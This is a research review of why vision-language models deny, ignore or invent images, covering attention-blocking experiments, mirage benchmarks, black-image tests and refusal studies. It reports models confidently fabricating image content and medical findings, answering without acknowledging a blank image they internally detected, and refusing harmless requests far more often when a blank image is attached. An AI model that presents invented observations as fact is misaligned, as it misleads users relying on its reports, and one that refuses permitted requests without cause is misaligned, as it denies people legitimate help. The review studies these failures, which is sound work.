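# Why vision-language models sometimes deny or ignore images, and what blocking their attention shows about model families

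## How a model takes in an image, and what denying or ignoring it means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user supplies a photograph and a question, and the model writes an answer. Sometimes the model answers that there is no image, although there is one. At other times its answer sounds like a description of the image but would have been the same for a different image.

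Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, deliberately produced such a denial. They gave several models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked for the name of the fruit and then the solution. The photograph stayed in the prompt, but the researchers blocked each model's access to it only at the step where the fruit's name was due. One of the models was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family (a family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe). It began in the requested format, "The fruit in the image is", but often continued with a statement that this was not applicable, in some cases because no image was provided. Under the same treatment, models from another family, LLaVA-OneVision, tended to guess a popular fruit or repeat a noun from the maths puzzle. Nobody has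 established why the two families differ.

### From pixels to words

These vision-language models have three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers). A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, also called the decoder, then processes a single sequence of vectors, in which some represent pieces of text and others, called image tokens, represent pieces of the image.

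The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an encoder that works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a small neural network, which returns a single image token. One token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens. In the 7B model, each token is a vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vector for a word. The model also encodes each image token's row and column. The original LLaVA had the same basic design, and the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes its image tokens as "visual words" placed in front of the text.

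The decoder writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one is chosen and added to the input for the next step. A single choice can therefore affect the rest of the sentence. After "The fruit in the image is", for example, choosing "not" instead of "straw" could lead the model to say that the fruit is not visible instead of naming a strawberry.

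The input order differs between the two model families. In the prompts that Gupta and colleagues used, LLaVA-OneVision received the image first, then the puzzle and instruction. Qwen2.5-VL received the puzzle and instruction first, then the image, with a special marker token on either side of it. The order determines which words can take up information from the image.

### Attention and the causal mask

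A decoder is a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most of the computation in a layer handles each position in the sequence separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it between two positions stops information from passing directly between them. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) base their method on this in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

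For each position the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The attention weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad M_{s,t} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t > s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the rows of Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d_k is their length. The score between positions s and t is the dot product of the query at s and the key at t, scaled down by √d_k. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that the weights in a row add up to 1. Position s then receives the average of all the values, weighted by its row of A. M is the causal mask. It adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, and since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, no position can draw on anything that comes after it.

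In this example, a sequence has three tokens: an image token, the word "fruit" and the word "is". The scores for "is" are 2 towards the image token, 1 towards "fruit" and 0 towards itself. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the bottom row below. The scores for "fruit" are 1 towards the image token and 0 towards itself.

| Weight given by | to the image token | to "fruit" | to "is" |
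|---|---|---|---|
| the image token | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "fruit" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "is" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

If we block attention from "is" to the image token by adding minus infinity to that score, the remaining weights become 0.73 for "fruit" and 0.27 for "is". This removes the direct route from the image to "is", but 73% of the mixture at "fruit" already comes from the image. If the next layer has the same weights and the same block, 73% of the mixture at "is" comes from "fruit", so about 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% comes indirectly from the image. (A real layer adds the mixture to what was already at the position, which changes the figures but not the route.) This is why Gupta and colleagues distinguish lazy blocking, which cuts off only the token being generated, from total blocking, which cuts off every token after the image.

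If "fruit" comes before the image token, the causal mask stops "fruit" from drawing on the image at all, so later tokens can't get information about the image through it. The puzzle and instruction in the Qwen2.5-VL prompts are in roughly this position, so only the answer and the few tokens between it and the image can receive any information from the photograph.

Real models do use the second-hand route. In four models of the LLaVA series, where the question follows the image, Zhang and colleagues found that general information about the picture moves into the question tokens in the lower layers, details of the relevant objects follow in the middle layers, and the combined result reaches the last position, where the answer forms, only in the higher layers. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-VL-32B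 when the image came before the question. On counting tasks with one-word answers, they cut the question tokens off from the image at every layer from a chosen one upwards. Accuracy fell if the cut began before about layer 44 for computer-generated scenes, or before about layer 24 for photographs. Cutting off the answer tokens did not measurably reduce accuracy. When the model reasoned step by step, cutting off the answer tokens did reduce accuracy, but much less once the model had written out the colours it needed for the count, so written text can also carry the picture's content.

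A correct answer under blocking is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the image. Osaka and colleagues note that, in their own measurements, a loss of zero means only that overall accuracy did not depend on one pathway at one position, and the information may have arrived by another.

Some models depart from this design. In Gemma 3, the tokens of one image can attend to each other in both directions, and the causal mask applies everywhere else, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the decoder's vectors in its first three layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The newer Qwen3.5 has three layers of linear attention, which takes less computation, for every layer of full attention, according to *Ovis-Embedding*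 (2026). Linear attention does not build the table of weights shown above, so blocking attention by editing that table would leave most of Qwen3.5's layers unchanged.

### Models that keep the image outside the sequence

Placing image tokens among the text tokens is now the dominant design, but there is an older alternative. In a cross-attention model the image vectors stay outside the sequence, and extra layers let the text tokens draw on them. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, write the two designs side by side. For a text token x_T that follows K text tokens, an image y of N tokens, and then more text:

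- with inserted image tokens, x_T attends to x_1…x_K, y_1…y_N and x_{K+1}…x_T in a single operation;
- with cross-attention, x_T attends to y_1…y_N in one operation and to x_1…x_T in another, and the model adds up the results.

Cross-attention usually needs its own parameters. The layers update the vectors in the sequence but not the image vectors, and in the standard form, the only image a text token can attend to is the most recent one. The design saves a good deal of memory, but such models have tended to be worse at reading charts and documents than models that place images in the sequence. Böhle and colleagues found that the gap shrank to a few percentage points on most benchmarks when they trained both designs the same way.

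Llama 3.2 Vision is the best-known recent example. It follows the design in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer. The text contains a single tag where the image belongs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* warns developers to put the question after this tag, because a mask in the cross-attention layers matches each question with the image just before it.

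The two designs should react differently to blocking. With inserted tokens, image and text share one softmax, so the weight that the image loses goes to the text. In the example above, the weight on "fruit" rose from 0.24 to 0.73. In a cross-attention layer, the image's contribution is a separate term in a sum, so removing it leaves the text weights unchanged. Meta describes Llama 3.2 Vision without an image as functionally the same as its text-only predecessor, Llama 3.1. But Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision both insert image tokens into the sequence, so this contrast cannot explain the difference between them.

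### What the text alone supplies

A decoder that gets nothing from the image must still generate a response from the question. Its language prior is what it would predict from the text alone. A model asked for the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" without a picture and will usually be right.

Training does surprisingly little to discourage this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) puts the argument in terms of information theory. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss that a model can reach from the question alone is the entropy H(A|Q), and with the image it is H(A|Q,V). The difference,

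$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q),$$

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest green. A model that never uses the image can get its loss down to 0.20 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), against zero for one that reads the colour perfectly. With an even split the gap would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains in training from using the picture.

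The paper adds that the language model is already heavily pretrained, so the text route predicts well from the start and leaves little error for the visual route to correct. It also claims that training data never contain absent or mismatched images, so a model hasn't learned how to respond to them and answers as if it saw whatever image the question suggests. "Never" may be too strong for some model families, since Gupta and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL-7B denies so often because its developers trained it to.

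### Denial, ignoring and mirage

A denial is an answer that there is no image, or that the thing asked about is absent or not applicable. A denial is false if a valid image reached the model undisturbed. A model ignores the image if its answer stays the same when the relevant part of the image changes. A mirage is an answer that describes or relies on an image that nobody gave the model.

The last term comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), whose definition also requires that the answer show no sign of doubt. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets a detail of a real image wrong, for example by adding a non-existent dog to a photograph. A model that describes a chest X-ray after the upload failed is wrong about having received an image.

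Two questions sort these cases: did image information reach the decoder, and does the answer acknowledge an image?

| | The answer treats an image as present | The answer is a denial |
|---|---|---|
| **Image information reaches the decoder** | An answer based on the image, or one that ignores it | False denial, if the image is valid and shows what the question asks about |
| **No image information reaches the decoder** | A mirage if the prompt had no image; a guess from the language prior if it had one | A denial that fits the decoder's input, whatever the prompt contained |

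The top left cell includes both the desired behaviour and one of the two faults. One answer isn't enough to tell which occurred, so a tester has to change the picture and ask again.

The reply from Qwen2.5-VL-7B belongs in the bottom right cell. "No image provided" is false about the prompt, but it is a roughly accurate description of what the decoder had to work with when it was due to name the fruit, and arguably a better one than "apple". However, the block lasted for only one step, and the model wrote "no image provided" several steps later, when it could attend to the photograph again. By then the sentence already contained "not applicable", and the decoder was continuing its own text as well as responding to the image.

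### Three ways to withhold an image

To test what a model does without an image, researchers can remove the image tokens, replace the image with something uninformative, or keep the image tokens and block attention to them. Results from one method may not hold for another, because each leaves different evidence that an image was supposed to be there.

Removing an image can leave considerable evidence of it behind, even though removal sounds like the cleanest method. For example, a question about "the fruit in the image" still implies an image. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) therefore describes prompts that drop the withheld input and also delete it from the list of inputs in the instructions. Removal can also happen inside the model. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deletes a random share of the image tokens, up to three quarters, after the projector and before the decoder. Because this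 removes only image tokens, any markers around them would remain.

When an image is replaced with another, the decoder still receives a full set of image tokens, which carry information about the replacement, such as whether it is grey, black or a picture of a cat. If the replacement is blank, a model would be right to say "the image is blank" but wrong to say "there is no image". In *To See or To Please* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the decoder's internal vectors could tell blank pictures from natural ones almost perfectly in all nine models tested, including models that nearly always made up an answer.

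The choice of replacement image affects refusals much more than accuracy. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on left-right questions fell from 82% to 49%, about chance, when a grey rectangle replaced the picture. Black, noisy, scrambled and mismatched pictures led to the same conclusion. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when given no image. It declined 840 times when given noise and 1,599 times when given a photograph of a cat. In 1,562 of the cat cases, it correctly replied that it could not answer because there was no chest. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86 to 87% of its correct answers under all three conditions.

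Blocking attention leaves the most traces of the image. The image tokens keep their places in the sequence, the wording of the prompt does not change, and with lazy blocking other tokens may already hold some of the picture's content. In Qwen2.5-VL, the decoder can also still attend to the two markers that show where the image begins and ends, but not to the tokens between them. The LLaVA-OneVision prompts had no such markers. This difference in the input is separate from any difference in training, and it is unknown whether it helps explain why one family denies and the other guesses.

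## What models say when the image is missing or blank

### Complaints from users

Users sometimes complain that a model denies having a picture they attached. In one bug report, a user gave a chat service a cartoon and asked what was wrong with it. The cartoon appeared normally in the chat window, and other pictures worked, but two models, GLM and Kimi K2, replied that they could not see an image. Both cited a note from the service that the user had attached no documents. GLM also spent part of its reasoning on a stray description of the cartoon, apparently left over from an automatic attempt to title the image.

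A software fault probably lost the cartoon between the chat window and the models, in which case their denials matched the input they received. This is a guess based on the replies, because the bug report doesn't include the request that the service sent. Proving a false denial would require a record of that request with a readable image in it. Without such records, the evidence for false denials in everyday use is weak, consisting only of anecdotes that don't show how often they happen.

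Complaints are also a biased sample, because users know something went wrong when a model says "I can't see an image" but may never find out when it gives a plausible description of an image it didn't receive. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model may give such a description when an upload fails or a program in a longer chain drops the file.

### Questions without a picture

Asadi and colleagues measured how often this happens with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that do not exist. It has ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as plain text through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), with no other instructions. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a request to answer from the image.

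GPT-5 then judged each reply, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any sign of uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the textbook features of that tissue.

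The judge's rule is rough. It measures whether a reply fails to mention the missing image, so a confident answer in general terms counts as a mirage even if it describes nothing. An invented description with a "probably" in it does not count. The first error raises the mirage rate and the second lowers it, so the rate is approximate.

Small changes to the prompt made mirages much more common. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with two sentences typical of benchmark prompts, telling the model that it was a vision-language assistant and should rely on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised mirage rates sharply.

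In the companies' own chat products, the models noticed the missing image more often than through the API, but adding the attachment line removed that advantage. The researchers suspect that the chat products have guardrails, which could be as simple as a hidden instruction listing the attachments. If so, the models relied on text about attachments in both the bug report and the mirages. Denials accompanied a note that there were no attachments, while mirages accompanied a note that there was one.

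When models invent medical findings, they also lean towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a skin photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. They told the model there was one attachment but supplied no image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment.

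### High scores without the picture

A mirage can still contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six image and video benchmarks with the pictures removed and the prompts unchanged. They defined the mirage score as a model's accuracy without pictures divided by its accuracy with them. The models' mirage scores averaged 70 to 80%.

That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 70% of yes/no questions right with pictures and guesses at random without them. Its mirage score would be 50/70, or 71%, from guessing alone. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions. On questions with four options, a model that scores 80% with pictures and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 31%, so chance can't explain most of the result on the multiple-choice tests.

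Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model that the researchers trained on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. Using only the wording of the questions and the patterns in the answers, it beat all the leading vision-language models on a held-out test and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. They infer that the model has two ways of working, a cautious one for open guessing and another in which it answers as if it could see the image and draws on hidden patterns. But the added sentences changed the task as well as the information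 the model had, and the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings.

They propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. This suggests that the filter does more than remove easy questions. It keeps questions that models guess wrong from the text, so a model that sticks to its wrong guess after seeing the picture is certain to fail.

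### How often models refuse

Phantom-0 counted replies that showed no doubt. Two other benchmarks counted refusals directly, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 questions for *OneScene-Bench*, each paired with two photographs of the same scene. Some ask how many different objects of one kind, for example chairs, appear across both views. Others ask whether the views are consistent, or which of two objects is nearer to a third. The researchers gave four models the questions without the photographs. They counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly stated that it could not answer without the missing visual information.

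| Refusals without images | Counting (700) | Consistency (300) | Spatial (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 300 | 293 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma's refusal rate varied as much between tasks as refusal rates did between models. It refused almost every spatial question but only 3% of the counting questions. All the prompts opened by mentioning two images and demanded a fixed form of answer, so neither feature alone can explain the gap. The counting prompt asked for a single integer "and no explanation", which may have discouraged refusals, but the researchers did not test this.

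The zeros also matter for the comparison between families, because Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-2, the successors to the two families in the fruit experiment, behaved alike here. LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered "yes" to every consistency question, as it did with the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 63.7% of the spatial questions correctly without images and 85.3% with them.

Medical exams produced a different pattern. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 questions with images from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions, both with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5 refused 289 questions (11.2%) and GPT-5 mini refused 524 (20.3%). The researchers reported a refusal rate of essentially zero for every other model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three sizes of Qwen3.5.

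There is one exception to this. On 121 questions whose answer options were pictures, Gemma-4-31B left about 22% blank and refused in words to answer about another 22%. Xun and colleagues did not estimate its refusal rate on the other questions.

GPT-5 seems to have refused mostly when the question's text gave little help. In its refusals, it used the required answer format but left the list of choices empty and explained in Japanese that the figure was missing. When the researchers sent the refused questions again and told the models to guess, both models got about 25% right, close to the 20% expected by chance. On the questions it did not refuse, GPT-5 got about 64% right without the images.

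Refusals also distort measurements of how much a model uses images. If refusals count as wrong answers, the images raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 23.1 percentage points. Leaving out the refused questions reduces the gain to 12.2 points. Counting refusals as wrong makes a model that refuses when the image is missing look more dependent on images than one that guesses, even if both use them equally.

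Newer models still rarely detect that important information is missing. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers withheld one input, such as a film's poster or its plot summary, and asked each model for an answer. Each model also had to predict what it would answer with the input restored, and to state whether it already had enough information. When the researchers restored the input, models typically changed their answers on film genres 70.1% of the time, but on every task they typically predicted a change at most 9.6% of the time. Models seldom reported needing more information, but were often right when they did.

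These prompts mentioned the withheld input, so the models did not have to notice that it was missing. Failing to notice a missing image is therefore only part of the problem, because a model can be told that an input is missing and still treat what it has as enough. The wording had some influence, since the prompt described repeating the same answer as normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers retested two models without that remark, the typical predicted change on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but in most settings it was still smaller than the real change.

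### Black images

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan asked nine open-weight models the same 1,000 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with the real photograph and once with a black rectangle of the same size. The questions asked whether an object was present, where things were, how many there were, or something that also required general knowledge.

The researchers wanted to know where the use of the image breaks down. They began with a measure of whether the black image registers at all, which they named Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD). For a set of prepared sentences such as "The image is completely black", they calculated how much more probable each became when the picture turned black:

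$$\mathrm{LAD} = \max_{a}\left[S(a \mid \text{black}, Q) - S(a \mid \text{real}, Q)\right]$$

Here, a is one of the prepared sentences, Q is the question, and S is the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens. If S rises from −4 to −1, LAD is 3, and each token becomes about 20 times as probable on average. The researchers required a LAD above 1.5, which means an average increase in token probability of more than about 4.5 times.

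The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how far the model's predictions move when the picture turns black:

$$\mathrm{VNS} = \sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{real}, Q)\,\ln\frac{P(w \mid \text{real}, Q)}{P(w \mid \text{black}, Q)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens w, and the score is an average over the 30% of positions where the predictions differ most. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% with the real picture. If the black picture lowers "yes" to 50%, the score is 0.37. If it lowers "yes" to 20%, the score is 1.15, which exceeds the researchers' threshold of 1.0.

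The Competition Score (CS) is the difference in average log-probability between the model's actual reply to the black image and the prepared sentence that gained most from blanking. Hong and Quan now use it only as a description. To decide whether a model refused, they have another language model classify the reply, and its classifications matched their own in about 95% of 200 checks.

| Category | LAD above 1.5? | VNS above 1.0? | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
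|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | No | Not applied | Any | 5.6% |
| Language Shortcut | Yes | No | Any | 18.6% |
| Visual Sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Makes up an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust Refusal | Yes | Yes | Declines or mentions the blank image | 47.8% |

"Sycophancy" is a loose name here, because no user was pressuring the model and Hong and Quan don't claim it was trying to please anyone. The shares also depend on the thresholds. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cuts Visual Sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7% and Robust Refusal from 51.6% to 32.0%. The plain rate of made-up answers does not depend on a threshold, so it is a safer basis for comparing models.

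| Model | Made-up answers, black image | Made-up answers, random noise | Robust Refusal, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.8% | 57.8% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 57.5% | 18.4% |
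| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 8.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 0.1% |

The models are 67% to 76% accurate with real photographs, but they differ widely in how often they answer when the image is missing or blank. In Hong and Quan's comparison, the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93 to 98% of pairs, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. The Pixtral figure covers only Visual Sycophancy, one of four categories. Across all four, Pixtral made up an answer 91% of the time.

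On black images, LLaVA-NeXT-7B made up far fewer answers than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-NeXT-7B belongs to the same series as LLaVA-OneVision, so these results don't support a simple split in which Qwen models deny and LLaVA models guess. Replacing the black images with random noise made Qwen2.5-VL-7B invent more answers and the larger Qwen2.5-VL model invent far fewer.

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often. Their figures support this for Llama 3.2 Vision but not for Qwen2.5-VL. In Llama 3.2 Vision, made-up answers rose from 45.8% in the 11B model to 76.4% in the 90B model. In Qwen2.5-VL, Visual Sycophancy rose from 25.5% in the 7B model to 40.1% in the 72B model, but made-up answers as a whole fell slightly and refusals increased. Most of the change came from Language Shortcut, which dropped from 27.5% to 4.7% because the larger model's predictions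 responded more to the picture, moving many of its replies into other categories. Both large models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form and the smaller ones did not, so size was not the only difference.

Moving from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL made a much bigger difference than changing model size. Hong and Quan hypothesize that post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model responds) taught Qwen3-VL to decline to answer. The way image features enter the decoder also changed between the two versions.

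### Noticing without saying so

A simple classifier could detect from a model's internal vectors that the picture was blank, even if the model made up an answer. Hong and Quan trained a classifier of this kind, called a linear probe, on each layer's vector at the last text token. In every model, the probe at the best layer was at least 99% accurate. In eight models, the probes were over 99% accurate from the first layer onwards. Llama 3.2 Vision reached that level by layer 4, which fits its cross-attention design.

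A probe could find a difference between any two sets of vectors. To rule this out, the researchers randomly labeled vectors from real photographs in three of the models, and the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% at every layer. The result shows that the vectors contain information about the blank picture, but not whether the model uses this information when choosing its answer, or whether it holds the correct answer to a question about a real picture.

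Readers can't see this signal in the replies. Two people outside the project read 150 replies without knowing the scores or the models' names. They agreed on 25 replies in the Visual Sycophancy category, and 20 of those gave a direct answer with no hint that the picture was blank.

Earlier versions of the study reported much more Visual Sycophancy because they counted a reply as such if the model assigned it a higher probability than the highest-scoring prepared refusal. But a model's own reply is almost always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the reply is itself a refusal. The test was positive for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached it, and it mislabelled 4,299 refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B made up answers in 1.1% of cases, but the old rule classified 98.9% of its replies as Visual Sycophancy.

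The correction reduced Visual Sycophancy from 75.9% to 28.1% of all pairs and raised Robust Refusal from zero to 47.8%. Higher accuracy is now associated with less Visual Sycophancy, not more as in the old figures. Hong and Quan did not rerun any experiments, so the difference comes entirely from how they classified the replies.

### Attaching or mentioning an image

An unrelated image can change how often a model refuses a request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied safety refusals, in which a model declines a request because it seems harmful. They sent 100 harmless requests that sound risky, each with and without a blank white image.

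With the blank picture, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It did not rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusal rates for plainly innocent requests barely changed in three of the four models. Telling the models to disregard the picture removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in the three whose rates had risen.

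Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more often when the system message mentioned an attachment. The researchers sent it no picture and varied a short system message. It refused 14% of the time with no message, 24% when the message told it to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when the message also referred to "any file attached". Replacing "file" with "image" made no difference.

These refusals to discuss self-harm differ from denials, in which a model says it has no image. The two can even move in opposite directions, since mentioning an attachment made the models in the mirage study less likely to admit that the image was missing. A benchmark that counts every refusal together would mix up the two effects.

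The results still suggest differences between models. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 28 to 32 percentage points more often with the blank picture in three separate runs, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate went from 38% to 37%. So Qwen3-VL differs from its predecessor in its safety refusals as well as in its response to black pictures. Pixtral-12B nearly always made up answers about black pictures, and the share of openly harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 48% to 81% when they came with the blank picture. A difference in post-training could account for both patterns, but Zhang and colleagues tested only the models' behavior and could not establish a cause.

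### Why Qwen3-VL-32B refuses in one test and not the other

Qwen3-VL-32B refused more reliably than any other model in the black-image study but never refused in OneScene-Bench. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Black-image study | OneScene-Bench without images |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | A full set, for a black picture | None |
| Pictures that the question is about | One | Two |
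| Task | Presence, position, counting, general knowledge | Counting, consistency and distance across two views |
| Mention of images | Varies with the question | The prompt opens by referring to two images |
| Form of the answer | A written reply | A single integer or a fixed phrase |
| What counts as a refusal | Declining, or stating that the picture is black | Stating that the question needs the missing images |
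| Refusals | 980 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,300 |

The image tokens are the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. A black picture gives the decoder something to describe. With no picture, the model has to detect that the image is missing even though the prompt is written as if there were one. That may be harder for Qwen3-VL, but it isn't harder for every model. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, Gemma-4-26B declined every question when it was given no image, and fewer when it was given noise or a picture of a cat.

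The prompt's wording could matter as much. In OneScene-Bench, the model is told that it has two images, and similar assertions raised mirage rates in the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Asadi and colleagues did not test Qwen3-VL, so how much such a claim affects it is unknown.

A strict answer format may also suppress refusals, because a model that follows it can't include an objection. Replies in the black-image study had more room for one, averaging 16 to 58 tokens in the seven models for which Hong and Quan report lengths. But Gemma-4-31B broke the format to refuse nearly every spatial question in OneScene-Bench, so a strict format doesn't stop every model from refusing. Qwen3-VL may just follow such instructions more strictly.

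Part of the gap comes from scoring. The black-image study counts "No, there is no dog; the image is completely black" as a refusal, while OneScene-Bench would probably count it as an answer. Hong and Quan's readers agreed on about 22 refusals, and two-thirds of those also gave a definite answer like this. The sample is small and covers several models, but if the same proportion held for Qwen3-VL-32B, about 330 of its 980 refusals would remain under the stricter rule, which is still far from zero.

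Neither study changed these conditions one at a time. A direct test would put Hong and Quan's 1,000 questions to Qwen3-VL-32B with the picture removed and everything else unchanged. If the model still refused nearly all of them, the wording, format or task in OneScene-Bench would be the likely reason for its zero there. If the refusals disappeared, that would suggest the image tokens had caused them. Running OneScene-Bench with two black pictures would test the same explanations by adding images instead of removing them.

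## Answers that ignore an image the model has received

A model can ignore a good picture and still answer correctly, which makes the failure hard to detect. A model that says a horse has four legs may have counted them or relied on what is usual for horses. The standard test keeps the question the same and changes the picture so that the right answer changes too. If the model repeats its old answer, it ignored the part that changed.

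### A fourth stripe

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, applied this test to familiar things. One of their pictures shows a shoe with the Adidas logo, which has three white stripes. All five models they tested counted three. The researchers then had an image generator add a fourth stripe and asked the same question. Four models still answered three. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, counted four, but like the others it said yes when asked whether this was an Adidas logo. (The benchmark marks that yes as an error, which is debatable.)

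The full benchmark, VLMBias, has seven kinds of picture, including animals with an extra leg, flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, and game boards with an extra or missing row. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every check question about unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, ranging from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini. Yes/no questions about optical illusions raise that mean, because the models scored 50.87% on them, about what guessing would give. The mean of the other six categories is 11.4%, and for animal legs it is 2.12%.

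The models gave the familiar answer in 75.70% of cases and some other wrong answer in only 7.25%. The kind of error matters more than the number of errors here, because models that tried to count and failed would have given a wider range of answers. The perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models can count, since they could have given those answers from memory.

The background seems to prompt the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues removed it, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made similar errors. Some of the pictures are also hard for people, whose scores ranged from about 45% to 96% under a time limit.

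### Was the detail encoded?

A model may fail to use a picture because the relevant detail never reached the decoder, or because the detail reached the decoder but didn't change the answer. On many ordinary test questions, a third possibility is that the text alone was enough to answer. A sharper visual encoder would help with a lost detail but not with an unused one. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), most proposed remedies assume that the model can't yet use the evidence.

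Some details probably do get lost. The models in the VLMBias study scored 17.57% on altered shoe logos but only 0.44% on altered car logos, perhaps because a badge takes up so little of a car photo. *Seeing without Looking* offers a possible mechanism. It found that the vectors for different parts of a picture become more alike in the deeper layers of a visual encoder, which would make small local differences harder to recover.

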